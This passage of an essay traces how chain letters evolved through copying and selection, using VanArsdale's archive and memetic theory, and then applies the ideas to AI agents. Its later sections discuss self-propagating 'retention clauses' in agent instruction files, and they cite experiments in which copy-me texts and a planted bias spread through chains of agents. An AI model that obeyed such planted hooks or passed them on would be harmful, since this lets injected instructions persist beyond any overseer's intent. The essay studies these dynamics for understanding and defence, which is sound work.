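None of this is evidence that the letter works. Only about one discarded letter in 41,700 was followed by a death on the ninth day, which is the ordinary death rate. At the same rate, about 24,000 deaths would have come nine days after the other four letters per person, which people did not discard in disbelief. But deaths that follow a broken chain get more attention. A family that finds a letter a dead man had not copied has a story to tell, while nobody has a reason to mention that a man who died had mailed his twenty copies the week before. Nobody hears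 about the nearly 1.5 billion times that someone threw a letter away and did not die on the ninth day, either.

VanArsdale suspects that most testimonials began as rumours about real events. When a letter has gone through a whole town, a man there who is hit by a train has quite likely broken the chain. Neighbours remark on it, somebody adds a note about the rumour to the letter, a later sender copies the note as a postscript, and eventually the story becomes part of the main text. This is plausible, but he documents no case in which a real death can be traced through all these steps. Some stories were probably invented.

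### How many, how soon and to whom

Every luck letter that VanArsdale knows of asks for a definite number of copies, which he calls the copy quota. It was nine in 1906, usually four or five from the late 1920s, twenty in the Bloomsbury letter, and as high as thirty elsewhere. A bigger quota puts more people off, but each person who obeys makes up for several who don't. If everyone either sends the full quota or throws the letter away, one recipient in five must obey a quota of five to keep the number of letters steady, but only one in twenty must obey a quota of twenty. Raising the quota from five to twenty can therefore drive away up to three quarters of the people who would have made five copies without reducing the total number of copies.

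VanArsdale has found no letter in his archive that threatens people for sending too few copies. The instruction is to make twenty, but bad luck comes only to people who send none. He infers that this vagueness helped, because an explicit threat would have led some people who might have sent three or four copies to reject the whole letter.

Deadlines became tighter. An 1888 letter raising money for Benjamin Harrison's presidential campaign asked for copies as soon as possible. By 1908 a luck letter required one copy a day for nine days, starting on the day it arrived, and by 1922 Good Luck letters, such as the one from Birmingham, allowed 24 hours for all nine. Speed matters because a rival letter may reach the same people first and use up their patience. But a strict deadline could also persuade a late reader not to bother. The Lose-then-win stories address this by showing that late readers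 can still benefit, as when Daddit gets his better job despite being late.

Advice on whom to send copies to also changed. The recipients were "friends" in an example from 1902, people to whom the sender wished good luck in 1922, and people to whom the sender wished prosperity during the Depression. The Bloomsbury letter has friends who need good luck, which would direct copies towards people in trouble, who might be more open to promises and threats. In 1979 "friends" became "people", perhaps because some senders didn't have twenty friends. These changes in wording are well dated, but their effect is much harder to know because the archive seldom shows who received the next copies.

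The same goes for the claim that a letter has been, or must go, around the world. VanArsdale proposes that it prompted people to send copies to distant places, where fewer people had already seen the letter, and he compares it to the hooks and parachutes on seeds. He gets some support from a charity letter that by 1905, after about four years in circulation, advised sending one copy to a friend nearby and the others as far away as possible. A December 1901 version did not include this advice, so at least one sender had evidently thought about distance, though this letter promised no luck.

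### Keeping copies readable

A letter can persuade everyone who reads it and still stop spreading if the copies are bad. Some senders tried to prevent this with direct orders, such as "Copy all I have written" from 1912 and "don't alter words or spelling" from 1914, both listed in VanArsdale's index. A 1975 money letter reproduced by Snopes includes an instruction to copy it completely. Such orders can't have been essential, since the Bloomsbury letter has none and its type later spread widely.

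Some words survived copying because typists could easily restore them. The unbeliever who throws the letter away was Zarin Berrachille in 1973, Dalin Nairchild in 1979 and Dalan Fairchild by 1983. After that the surname mostly stayed the same, while the first name kept changing, to Dallas, Darlene, Nolan and others. "Fairchild" is made of two ordinary words, so a typist who can read only half of it can guess the rest. VanArsdale calls this self-correcting text. It preserved the name but did not make anyone send more letters. He concludes that "Fairchild" became common as a rider, a feature that spreads only because it is in the same text as something that spreads well.

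The "Car" story, which first appeared around 1988, may have kept chain letters legible by prompting readers to retype faint copies. In the story, a young woman in California receives a copy so faded she can barely read it. She means to retype it but puts it aside, and then has various problems, including expensive car repairs. When she finally types it out, she gets a new car. A reader with a faint photocopy is in the same position, and without the story might have thrown it away. If that reader retypes the letter, the new copies are crisp and can go through many more rounds of photocopying.

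VanArsdale has some evidence that this happened. The sender of an August 1995 letter in The Paper Chain Letter Archive (1995) added "I have retyped it again today in 1995" directly after the story. Another letter lists twenty supposed dates of retyping, ten of them in 1992. These letters show that some people acted on the story's suggestion. VanArsdale also checked whether letters with the story were clearer on average than letters without it, but his sample was inconclusive. He admits that the car in the story may have mattered more than the typing. Most people who keep a letter past its deadline will soon have some trouble, often with a car, and many of them would like a new one. Letters with the Kiss title kept circulating without the story.

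Retyping gave people a chance to make new mistakes. The Paper Chain Letter Archive (1996) has two examples. In a letter from May 1996, the office employee is now Cado Raddit, who does not believe the letter, throws it away and dies. In one from that September, Carlos Daddits loses his job, finds the letter, throws it away and dies. A typist probably skipped from "the letter" in one story to the same words in the next. In both versions the employee no longer gets his better job, so a reader who has missed the deadline has one less reason to comply. Both letters still offer a second chance in the Car story.

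### Stored or circulated

Many letters threaten people who throw them away and also tell people not to keep them. A 1927 letter opens with "DO NOT KEEP THIS", and another from the same month includes "Do not lose it". A short letter printed in a North Carolina newspaper (The Paper Chain Letter Archive, 1955) gives the recipient 24 hours to get rid of it. The two demands are compatible, since a letter spreads only if its reader neither destroys it nor puts it away.

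Sonia John, who had a copy of the letter on her wall, kept it for ten years without sending it on. In her message to Bennett and colleagues, she compared getting the letter to finding an overdue bill and calculated that stamps, envelopes and photocopies would cost her about $20. She remembered the letter's threats and said she had had some bad luck over those years, but she still didn't send it. Her copy had a fitness of 1, because there was one letter before each round and one after it. A letter with that fitness can last, but it becomes a smaller share of the total whenever other letters multiply.

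Getting people to keep a text helps it spread more if somebody else makes the copies. The Letters from Heaven, older texts that claimed divine authorship, promised blessings to any house that held one. Peddlers sold them, and an editor in 1884 suspected that the sellers had written the promise themselves. VanArsdale quotes a message from a ten-dollar bill in 1998 that promises money to whoever receives it and asks them to write the same on ten other bills. Since people don't throw money away, the message can stay in circulation for years even if no reader believes it. An entry in an agent's instruction file has a similar advantage, because the program can load it every session without anyone copying it.

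A stored letter can occasionally start circulating again. VanArsdale thinks that in the late 1960s someone kept a letter of an older type, with a quota of five, for a few years. By 1972 the old letter was circulating at the bottom of an office joke about ruined tycoons and the benefits of golf, although its type had nearly stopped circulating on its own. Around 1990 a version without the joke was passing between media executives and celebrities, who attached cover notes on their own letterheads. Many said they were afraid to break the chain, but VanArsdale thinks they mostly wanted to show who had sent it to them.

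## How could one small phrase take over the whole population?

In May 1979 VanArsdale received an anonymous Death-Lottery letter at his home in California. It had the usual stories about the officer's $70,000 and the general in the Philippines, but at the bottom somebody had added "REMEMBER NO MONEY. PLEASE DON'T IGNORE THIS. IT DOES WORK." He has found no letter from before 1979 with this postscript, but the 160 Death-Lottery letters he counts from 1980 onwards all descend from letters that had it. Because copying compounds, even a tiny advantage from the postscript would have been enough to produce this result.

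### One more person in a hundred

VanArsdale starts with a letter that has a quota of twenty copies and is neither spreading nor dying out. Suppose five of every hundred recipients send all twenty copies and the rest send none, so a hundred letters lead to a hundred new ones. Then someone adds a postscript that persuades one more person in each hundred to comply. Six people now send 120 copies, which gives the new version a fitness of 1.2. One extra person makes such a difference because only five in a hundred were complying before.

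To turn this into a speed, VanArsdale needed to know how long one round of copying takes. A few letters contain a record of this, because each sender copied the dates at the bottom and added a new one. One letter has 72 dates from August 1979 to December 1980, about seven days apart on average, and another from 1982 has 34, about eight days apart. A week also fits the letter's 96-hour deadline plus three days in the mail.

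Growing at 20 per cent a week, the new version doubles every 27 days. Twenty copies become 20 × 1.2^t after t weeks, so there would be 26 million after eighteen months, or about 77 weeks.

The real number could hardly have reached 26 million, which would be enough letters for 15 per cent of American adults at the time. VanArsdale estimates, from one source and a few inquiries, that a typical American adult received at least twelve luck letters between 1970 and 2000. That would put about 1.3 million in circulation at any moment, a number the new version would reach after fourteen months. From this he draws his "one-in-a-hundred rule", which says that a version with this advantage doubles every month at first and is the only one circulating within about two years.

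The rule depends on the high quota. With a quota of five, if one more person in a hundred complies, the output rises only from 100 copies to 105. At that rate, twenty copies would grow to about 860 in eighteen months.

Whether the improved version spreads also depends on luck. If each of the first twenty recipients has a 6 per cent chance of complying, there is a 29 per cent chance (0.94^20) that none of them does. When later rounds are included, the chance that the improved version dies out rises to about two in three.

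The older version declines although nobody has changed it. VanArsdale explains this by supposing that, for every 200 older letters received, ten people used to send twenty copies each, replacing the 200. Now one of the ten has just sent out the new version, and throws the older one away when it arrives a week later. The other nine together send only 180 copies. If this happens every week, the older version shrinks by 10 per cent each time and halves every 46 days. Starting from 1.3 million, about 5,300 would be left after a year and 22 after two years.

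The 10 per cent is only an illustration, and the real decline could easily have been faster. Suppose so many letters are circulating that only five people in a hundred now comply with the new version, instead of six, which is just enough to keep its numbers steady. If compliance with the older version has dropped in the same proportion, its numbers fall by 17 per cent a week and halve every 27 days.

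### The takeover in the archive

VanArsdale's counts show several changes to the end of the letter. The early Death-Lottery letters ended with a list of previous senders. By 1976 some people had stopped including it, perhaps because updating it was a nuisance once they could photocopy the page. The postscript appeared later.

| Years | List of senders, no postscript | No list, no postscript | Only "Do not send money" | Full postscript, or descended from it |
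|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1976–77 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1978–79 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1980–81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1982–83 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 1984–2005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 138 |

The numbers around 1979 are small, but the change is too sharp to be an accident of sampling. In a random ordering of the 29 letters from 1978 to 1983, the four without the full postscript would all fall among the first seven only about once in 680 tries. That calculation assumes the letters were collected independently, which is not entirely true, because VanArsdale got large groups of letters from a handful of folklorists. One of them, Michael Preston, collected a letter without the postscript in June 1979 and reported one with it that July. But the 138 later letters came from many people, so only the exact timing of the takeover is in doubt.

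Judging from a handful of letters, the old and new versions were about equally common by the summer of 1979. With an advantage of one person in a hundred, the postscript would have needed fourteen months to become that common, so somebody must have written it around the spring of 1978. VanArsdale thinks it may have been up to a year older than his copy from May 1979, which is just about compatible with that date. If it was written later, its advantage must have been larger.

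The postscript was probably written in two steps. A letter from January 1979 ends with "DO NOT SEND MONEY!" but has none of the other new wording. Somebody later added the request not to ignore the letter and the assurance that it works.

Some of the letters in the last column have lost part of the postscript. One from January 1982 has only "Remember no money", and several from August 1984 onwards are missing "It works". VanArsdale includes them because of other phrases. The January 1982 letter promises luck "provided you in turn send it back out", says fate "has no price", and contains the sentence "I, myself, now forward it to you." All three phrases are in the letter from May 1979, and none is in any letter that he places before the postscript. Someone could have invented one of them twice, but it is much more likely that all three came from an ancestor with the full postscript, which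 a photocopier or a typist later cut short. The letters from 1984 onwards still have the first two phrases, but no longer "I, myself".

So the table shows that the descendants of one letter took over. It does not show that the postscript was the reason.

### Was it really the postscript?

The other new phrases make it hard to tell. A July letter in the Paper Chain Letter Archive (1979) has all three, as well as the postscript. Preston's June letter, in the same archive (1979), has none of them and ends with "For no reason should this chain be broken."

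The condition on the promise of luck mattered more than the remark about fate or the "I, myself" sentence, and VanArsdale doubts that those two made much difference. Earlier letters had promised luck within four days of the letter's arrival. The condition made luck a reward for sending the letter on, so a hopeful reader could no longer just wait for it.

There is also a good case for the postscript. People often look at the end of a letter to see who signed it, so they now saw right away that nobody wanted their money. "Please do not ignore this. It works" is also friendlier than an order not to break the chain. A money letter circulating in 1978 had a similar ending, and VanArsdale suggests that each letter may have helped the other.

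But the letter later did well without the postscript. A version without "It works" became common in the 1990s, and when people copied the text onto the internet, they soon dropped the whole postscript but kept the condition. Neither case settles the matter, because the 1990s version had gained a second popular title, which may have made up for the lost words, and e-mail readers had less reason to look for a signature at the bottom of a page.

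The obvious test is to compare letters that have only one of the two changes, but nearly all later letters have both, like one from February 1982 in the Paper Chain Letter Archive (1982). VanArsdale has one exception of each kind. The letter from January 1982 has the condition but only the start of the postscript, and a letter from April 1981 has the full postscript but not the condition. The January 1982 combination never turned up again, which he takes as a sign that the condition was not very effective by itself. But the April 1981 combination never turned up again either, and most new versions die out by chance even if they are better. Two letters are too few to settle the question, and VanArsdale himself concludes that it is nearly impossible to judge.

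The wording may not fully explain why the new version took over. The new version would also have had a head start if early copies happened to reach a close circle of people who always passed such letters on.

### Features that come along for the ride

Whichever change was responsible, the others spread with it. A rider can spread this way because someone who photocopies a letter copies all of it, including the parts that do nothing. VanArsdale calculates that a new version with a fitness of 1.2 would produce about 1,200 identical letters before anyone had to retype it, assuming retyping is needed after thirteen rounds of photocopying. A misspelled name on the first copy would therefore be on all 1,200 letters, even though it gave no one a reason to copy them.

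Sometimes we can recognise a rider because it doesn't replace its alternatives. VanArsdale counts 25 letters from 1990 to 1992 with only the Love title, and 24 of them have the car story. In many of them Gene Welch loses his wife after 51 days instead of six, and no letter in the archive has "51 days" without the car story. The two became common together, but letters with the car story and "six days" were still circulating in 1996 and 1997. If "51 days" had persuaded even one more person in a hundred, the "six days" letters should have disappeared within about two years, so "51 days" was probably a rider.

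A rider can even be slightly harmful, as long as the letter's other features more than make up for it. Useful changes can also be lost. Somebody may have made a small improvement to a letter without the postscript in 1979, and it would have disappeared with all the other letters of that kind. VanArsdale still finds that small improvements build up over the decades. One reason he gives is that an improvement makes its letter more common, and a common letter is more likely to be the one that happens to get the next big advantage.

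The same thing could happen in an instruction pool. If agents copy whole files, a line such as "never skip this" could become common just because it was in the same file as a command that worked. Counting how often the line occurs would not show whether the line itself helped the file spread.

### Why "Fairchild" survived

The man who throws the letter away kept the name Fairchild partly because a successful letter carried it and partly because typists could restore it from a few readable characters. He appears as Caren Wichile in April 1978, and as Darinn Meirchild and Dalin Nairchild in Preston's two letters from the summer of 1979. Only one of those two letters has the postscript, so the ending "-child" is probably older than the postscript. VanArsdale (2015) also lists a Delon Fairchild from 1979, in a letter with the postscript, and the Paper Chain Letter Archive (1980) has a Nevin Fairchild.

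In a handwritten letter in the Paper Chain Letter Archive (1983), many copies removed from its original, the first name has become "Bolier" but "Fairchild" is unchanged. An easy name like "Fairchild" has higher copying fidelity, the chance that text survives copying. Suppose typists get an easy name right 99 times in 100 and a strange one 70 times in 100. After ten retypings, the easy name survives in about 90 per cent of the letters that started with it, and the strange one in about 3 per cent. The two names have the same fitness, because the number of letters is the same in both cases.

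A name that is easy to restore can last, but it needs a successful letter to become common. VanArsdale points out that if the ancestor of the letters with the Kiss and Love titles had named the man Zarin Rurreasville, that name would have been everywhere for a while, until copying errors destroyed it. The word "Victoria" lasted in a similar way in an older story about a lottery winner. Between 1928 and 1933 the winner was Mr Owen, Mr DeAlverdyde Cuiba, Mr Deasespyde Gubiaco, Mrs Barnes and Mr Haress, but Victoria remained part of the name or the address. It became "Fictoria" only in 1934, perhaps because of a newspaper's typing error.

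### Why no letter keeps growing

No letter can go on doubling every month, because people get tired of it. In *Extinction of paper luck chains*, VanArsdale (1995) argued that people are less likely to copy a chain letter if they have already received others like it. He had no survey to prove this, but he noted that luck letters had neither died out nor covered the earth, so their average fitness over many years must have been extremely close to 1. Fatigue would explain how it stayed there. When letters are common, most recipients have seen one before and fewer comply, but as letters become rare, more people have never had one and compliance recovers.

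A letter's success can therefore limit its later spread. The verse from Proverbs at the top of the 1979 letter had been familiar for years, and VanArsdale suspects that people came to recognise it as a nuisance from the previous decade. By 1984 the letters in his archive had dropped the verse and had new titles, but their text was nearly the same.

Rival letters also reduce each other's numbers, but only if they reach the same people, so the one-in-a-hundred rule applies only within a single audience. For example, the car story took over among letters with the Love title but not among Kiss letters. VanArsdale concludes that the two titles had partly different audiences, and guesses that "Kiss someone you love" appealed more to the young.

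Paper letters eventually lost their audience to e-mail. In June 1995, VanArsdale predicted that luck letters would disappear from the American mail by 2000. Young people were getting e-mail before they got much paper mail, so they saw the electronic versions first and were already tired of them when a paper letter arrived. He argued that a better paper letter would not help, because somebody would put it on the internet.

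He was nearly right. For the main series of luck letters in English, his archive has 20 from 1996, nine from 1997, one each from 1998 and 1999, and only six from the next twelve years. He collected less actively after 1997, but thinks he would have found many more if even a tenth of the earlier number had still been circulating. Fatigue may not have been the main cause of the decline. People who wanted to comply could forward an e-mail for almost nothing instead of buying envelopes and stamps for twenty paper copies. Anyone with doubts could also search online for a phrase from the letter and find out what it was.

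The text outlasted the paper letters. A Death-Lottery letter with the "It works" postscript appeared on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, as early as 1982. Online versions at first kept the quota of twenty, but most soon had a quota of ten.

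## What does memetic theory add, and where does it fail?

Chain letters multiplied without doing much for the people who copied them. Memetic theory generalizes this to claim that a piece of culture can become common because its features lead people to copy it, even if it does nothing for them. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in the last chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that passes from mind to mind by imitation. His examples include tunes, catchphrases, fashions in clothes and ways of making pots.

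Dawkins argued that a custom may have evolved simply because it is "advantageous to itself". He was answering colleagues who looked for a biological advantage behind every custom, and who might say, for instance, that tribal religion lasted because it held hunting groups together. One of his examples was celibacy. A gene for celibacy would normally disappear, because its carriers would have no children. But if priests teach boys the religion, and marriage would leave them less time to teach, the idea that priests should stay single could spread better than the idea that they should marry, even though single priests leave no descendants.

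The claim is only that what spreads need not benefit the people who spread it. Sometimes it does. For example, a recipe can spread because the food is good, and everyone who passes it on may gain. In notes to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins wrote that he was not sure human culture could support a Darwinian process at all. He had mainly wanted to show that genes are not the only possible replicators.

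Memetic theory doesn't require memes to have desires. In a lecture defending the theory, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (1996) allowed herself phrases such as "memes want x" only if she could translate them into longer ones such as "memes that have the effect of producing x are more likely to survive".

### Longevity, fecundity and fidelity

According to Dawkins, a successful replicator needs longevity, fecundity (many copies) and copying fidelity. He thought the longevity of any single copy mattered least. His own memory of "Auld Lang Syne" would die with him, but the tune would go on. For a clause inside a longer text, the three qualities combine like this:

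fitness = s + b × f

Here s is the chance that the existing copy survives the round, b is the average number of new copies of the text, and f is the chance that the clause survives in each new copy. As an invented example, suppose nobody keeps a chain letter, so s is 0, and each letter leads to 1.2 new ones. If typists preserve the clause 95 per cent of the time, its fitness is 1.14. If they preserve it only 60 per cent of the time, its fitness is 0.72 and it dies out. Suppose instead that a clause in an agent's note has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each round, and that agents copy it elsewhere once in twenty rounds. Its fitness is 1.04 if 95 per cent of copies preserve it and 1.02 if only 60 per cent do. So the longevity of a single copy, which Dawkins played down, could be the most important of the three in an instruction pool.

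Dawkins also used "Auld Lang Syne" to show how a change can spread without helping anyone. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everybody sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins argued that the hissing "s" and sharp "k" of "sake" carry across a noisy room, so a child who doesn't know the words picks them up even if only one person is singing them. This is plausible, but he had no counts to support it, and the extra words may fit the tune better. He said the real test would be an experiment in which a few people started singing "God saves our gracious Queen", to see whether the extra "s" caught on.

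### Bait and hook

Some texts are easy to hear and also ask to be copied. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, discussed such "viral sentences" in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. Blackmore recounts in *The Power of the Meme Meme* that readers sent in examples that used bait and hooks. The simplest was "Copy me!" Others added an offer of three wishes or a curse on anyone who refused.

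The sentence "Copy me, and I'll grant you three wishes" combines a hook with bait. The hook is the instruction, "copy me", and the bait is the three wishes, which give the reader a reason to follow it. Hardly anyone would follow the hook alone, and a reader who saw only the bait might enjoy the promise and do nothing. The bait doesn't have to be true, because the reader makes the copy before finding out about the wishes. A retention clause can have the same two parts. In "Never delete this rule, or the build will fail", the hook is the instruction to a curator to keep the line, and the bait is the threat about the build.

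Dawkins (1991) argued in *Viruses of the Mind* that self-propagating texts need surroundings that copy information accurately and obey the instructions in it. Cells do both for viruses and computers do both for computer viruses, while human brains do both less reliably. An AI agent that works from stored files meets these conditions rather well, since the program can copy a file exactly and the model is designed to follow instructions.

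Three years later, Goodenough and Dawkins (1994) applied the idea to a chain letter. *The 'St Jude' mind virus*, published in *Nature*, reproduced a letter that Goodenough had received in Vermont that March. PubMed, the medical database, indexes the piece under both "Viruses" and "Wit and Humor as Topic". The Paper Chain Letter Archive holds the text as *With Love All Things are Possible* (1994). It is a late Death-Lottery letter with the story about the car and the assurance that it works. The hook is the usual order to make twenty copies. The bait includes a lottery prize of $20 million, $40 million for an officer named Joe Elliot and, as a threat, the death of Fairchild.

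Unlike a cell infected by a virus, a person who received a luck letter could ignore it, and most did. Dawkins allowed for this by saying that people obey such instructions only with some probability, and even a low probability is enough to keep a letter spreading if each recipient is told to make many copies.

### Do people copy ideas or rebuild them?

The most serious objection to memetics is that people don't usually copy ideas. *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (Sperber, 2000) argues that a chain of events can link two very similar cultural items even though neither inherited its form from the other.

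*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) illustrates his point with several examples. One person's laugh sets off another's, and the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh. A child can imitate the sound of the word "dog", but has to work out its meaning from what people seem to be talking about. A student who sees a lecturer misspell a word on the board writes it correctly in her notes.

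The misspelling disappears as soon as it reaches a student who can spell, whereas exact copying would have kept it in every later set of notes. The correct spelling survives even careless copying because all the students already know it. Claidière and colleagues use the term "attractor" for a form that people tend to produce from many different starting points. They argue that people in different places agree on what counts as a typical red because their similar eyes and brains pull each learner towards the same shade. In *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive*, Scott-Phillips (2017) turned one of Sperber's thought experiments into a real one. He concluded that to explain stability, one has to explain why people copy so accurately if they are copying, but why some forms are so easy to rebuild if they are rebuilding.

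Selection among memes requires Lewontin's condition that offspring resemble their parents. Memetics therefore has a problem if every version of a story drifts towards the same attractor, because the descendants of a good version and a bad one soon look alike and selection can't favour either.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to chain letters. In *Conclusion*, the final chapter of the book that contains Sperber's paper, Robert Aunger lists Sperber's three criteria for replication: the original has to help cause the copy, the copy has to resemble it, and the information that makes them alike has to come from the original. Laughter fails the third, but Aunger judges that chain letters, photocopies and faxes meet all three. A photocopier reproduces the name Fairchild however it is spelled in the original.

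Typists did reconstruct a little of the text themselves. In the *Nature* letter, the reader will have luck "pending in turn you send it on", while other letters with the same title have "providing" instead of "pending". Perhaps someone could not read the word and guessed. But nobody could have guessed the stories, so they must have come from an earlier letter.

Aunger doesn't think this rescues memetics. He reserves "meme" for information that passes between minds, and finds that no existing account of copying in brains meets Sperber's criteria. He wants someone to find the mechanism. Blackmore replies that Darwin's theory made considerable progress before anyone knew about genes. Aunger answers that genes, individual learning and inherited tools now offer rival explanations of why people resemble each other, so memes need better evidence than Darwin did. The dispute hardly matters for texts,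 since a chain letter or an instruction file can be a replicator whether or not anything in a brain counts as a meme.

The anthropologist Gil-White, in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, thinks both camps worry too much about perfect copying, because selection can build up improvements without it. But there must be a limit to how inaccurate the copying can be. In another essay, Gil-White imagines a monkey hitting one random key while he is writing. The typo is very unlikely to improve the essay, and a program that shuffled every letter would be far less likely to. Claidière and colleagues also leave room for selection, which they treat as a special case of attraction. But *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* points out that their definition of attraction covers every kind of cultural change, so calling something an attractor explains little until somebody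 says what pulls people towards it.

### What is the unit?

Critics also ask how big a meme is. Dawkins wondered whether a symphony is one meme or whether each movement, phrase or chord is. He decided that a meme is whatever stretch people copy faithfully enough for selection to act on, so one phrase of Beethoven's Ninth counts if a radio station uses it as its call sign. Blackmore adds that biologists have the same trouble with genes, and that for many questions the size does not matter. VanArsdale's work supports her, because he could count a postscript, a title or a whole letter, depending on what he wanted to find out.

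Dawkins's answer works less well for ideas. A few pages after admitting that he is on "shaky ground" about copying fidelity, he defines the meme of Darwin's theory as whatever all the people who understand the theory have in common, and excludes the differences between their versions. This definition hides the fidelity problem without solving it, because it places every mistake outside the meme, so nobody can ever miscopy the meme.

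The same difficulty comes up whenever a copyist paraphrases. Bourrat and Charbonneau (2022) imagine someone who doesn't know Mandarin watching children play telephone in it and trying to judge how much the message has changed. The observer can't tell which differences in pitch change the meaning. Similarly, changes in an instruction's wording are an unreliable guide to changes in its meaning. "Never run the tests together" and "run the tests one at a time" are worded differently but are the same rule. If an agent drops "never" from the first, it removes only one word but reverses the rule.

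### Deliberate changes and useful ideas

Genes don't mutate in order to improve, whereas people often change a text on purpose. Percival, otherwise a critic of Dawkins, doesn't see this as a reason to give up a Darwinian account in *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?*. A scientist may plan a search for new hypotheses but cannot foresee which ones will turn up or which will survive criticism, so planning and blind trial are mixed at every stage. They are mixed in chain letters too. VanArsdale writes that the successful changes to the letters included copying errors and offhand comments as well as calculated innovations.

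A sender who adds an offhand postscript to a chain letter is guessing at what will persuade the next reader. Selection then explains which postscripts survive, because letters with unpersuasive ones stop being copied. Selection adds little to the explanation when the sender knows exactly what will persuade people, since the sender's foresight accounts for the result. Dawkins made a similar point about computer viruses in 1991. They did not strictly evolve, because programmers invented them, but he expected them to get better at hiding whether by evolution or by design. Anyone who wants to prevent that improvement still needs to know which process is producing it.

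Useful ideas are another difficulty for memetics, and Aunger points out that most culture is good for people. A better compass may spread because sailors choose the compass that works or, in memetic terms, because its usefulness gets sailors to copy the design. Both descriptions predict the same thing. Memetics makes a different prediction only when the ideas that spread are not the ones that help people. Chain letters are a good example of memetics because they are nearly useless, but this also makes them a poor guide to culture in general.

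Percival mainly objects that the word "virus" plays down truth and logic. He argues that being reasonable helps an idea spread, and that scientific theories are better examples of long-lived, faithfully copied memes than the religious doctrines Dawkins had in mind. Dawkins had already denied that science is a virus. He wrote that good programs spread because people evaluate and recommend them, while computer viruses spread only because they contain the instruction to spread.

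But anyone who replies this way concedes much of Percival's argument. They now have to examine the reasons for believing an idea to decide whether it is a virus, because the way it spreads cannot settle the question. "Boil your water and tell your neighbours" has a hook, and it is excellent advice in a cholera outbreak. "Do not delete this file, it is the only copy of the customer records" has the form of a retention clause, and it may be true.

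### When language models retell a text

Language models can copy a text exactly, but they often paraphrase it. Researchers study how this changes the text with transmission chains, in which each participant works from the previous participant's version, as in the game of telephone. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) traces the method to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who used it to study how memories change in retelling. Acerbi and Stubbersfield in 2023, and Perez and colleagues in 2024, ran early transmission chains with language models.

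Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, took the first sentences of 450 books, film scripts and news stories and had a model rephrase each one fifty times. They gave the model only the latest version each time. Using four fairly small models, they compared always picking the most likely next word with picking at random among likely words.

When the models always output the most likely next word, most chains soon settled on one sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Every second version was therefore identical, but the model cannot have copied the word "begin", because the sentence it was given each time had "start" instead. This is just what Sperber warned about. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same opening sentence, ended up alternating between a story that "commences"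 and a narrative that "begins", so where the chain settled depended partly on the model.

Random choice kept the chains producing new sentences for much longer. Switching between two models or between different prompts also added variety, though some sentences still recurred. Single sentences often recurred word for word, but whole paragraphs rarely did.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used longer chains and a looser instruction. Each chain consisted of 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, each given a text and asked to share its important parts with the next agent. They ran every chain 100 times. One text was an invented 195-word news story about library repairs in a city called Riverside. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details they tracked survived, with most of the loss in the first twenty steps, and the text shrank to about 50 words. The city's name survived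 in every run, but the vote count survived in only 30 per cent. Expressions of doubt, such as "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step.

The name Riverside meets Sperber's criteria, since a model could hardly have worked it out from the rest of the story. Tone was not copied in this way. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners with the same facts but tones ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the gap between the most and least assertive texts shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60 after 100 steps. The hesitant texts became firmer and the emphatic ones milder, all moving towards 4.4, so the final tone depended very little on the original. A model can therefore copy a text's names while rebuilding its tone.

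The effect of this on a phrase like "never skip this" is hard to predict. The three most emphatic texts lost 2.27 points on average, which suggests that models might tone the phrase down. But in a neutral discussion of data privacy, the share of instructional wording such as "ensure" and "it is important to" rose from 1.13 to 3.08 per cent. The original had no numbered or bulleted lists, and the final versions had 1.13 on average. So models may also add instructions that the original lacked, and many notes in a pool could contain "it is important to" without having inherited it from a common ancestor.

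Neither experiment tested selection, because every text had exactly one successor however persuasive it was. The models also relayed sentences and articles, with no rules to maintain. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) instead studies a chain in which text is passed on through training. In each of ten generations, the researchers train a fresh copy of the same base model on text from the previous generation's model, so changes build up only in the text. An agent that starts each session with only its files is in a similar position, except that its files don't change its weights.

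### Copying and rebuilding in an instruction pool

Agents' instructions can be copied or reconstructed. A program that reloads or copies a file preserves every word, while a model that merges notes or summarises a session reconstructs the instructions, as the agent did when it shortened the rule about database tests.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose that each time a model rewrites a pool of rules, it drops "never skip this" from 40 per cent of the rules that have it and adds it to 10 per cent of those that don't. If every rule has the phrase at first, the share falls to 60 per cent, then 40, 30 and 25. If no rule has it, the share rises to 10 per cent, then 15, 17.5 and about 19. Whatever the starting share, attraction moves it towards 20 per cent, even though no curator has favoured any rule.

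If a curator keeps every rule with the phrase but deletes a fifth of the others after each rewrite, the share of rules with the phrase settles at about 29 per cent. If the model copied the rules exactly instead, the same curator would raise the share from 20 per cent to about 96 per cent in twenty rounds, and it would keep rising. Constant rewriting can therefore stop a phrase from taking over a pool even when curators favour it, but it can also keep putting the phrase back after someone has removed it.

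## Do self-propagating texts already spread among AI agents?

Self-propagating texts have spread among AI agents in experiments. Papadopoulos and colleagues got agents to pass on texts containing requests to be copied, in one test through twenty agents in a row. The evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker, because people did a lot of the writing and copying.

A text that spreads among agents has evolved in the chain-letter sense only if repeated copying and selection have changed it. A text may also spread without having evolved, whether an attacker designed it to spread, a person wrote it for fun, or a model produced it while working on something else.

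Attacks designed to spread among AI agents can work. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in one of six agents and found that it spread through the whole network, though it weakened along the way.

### One persistent sender

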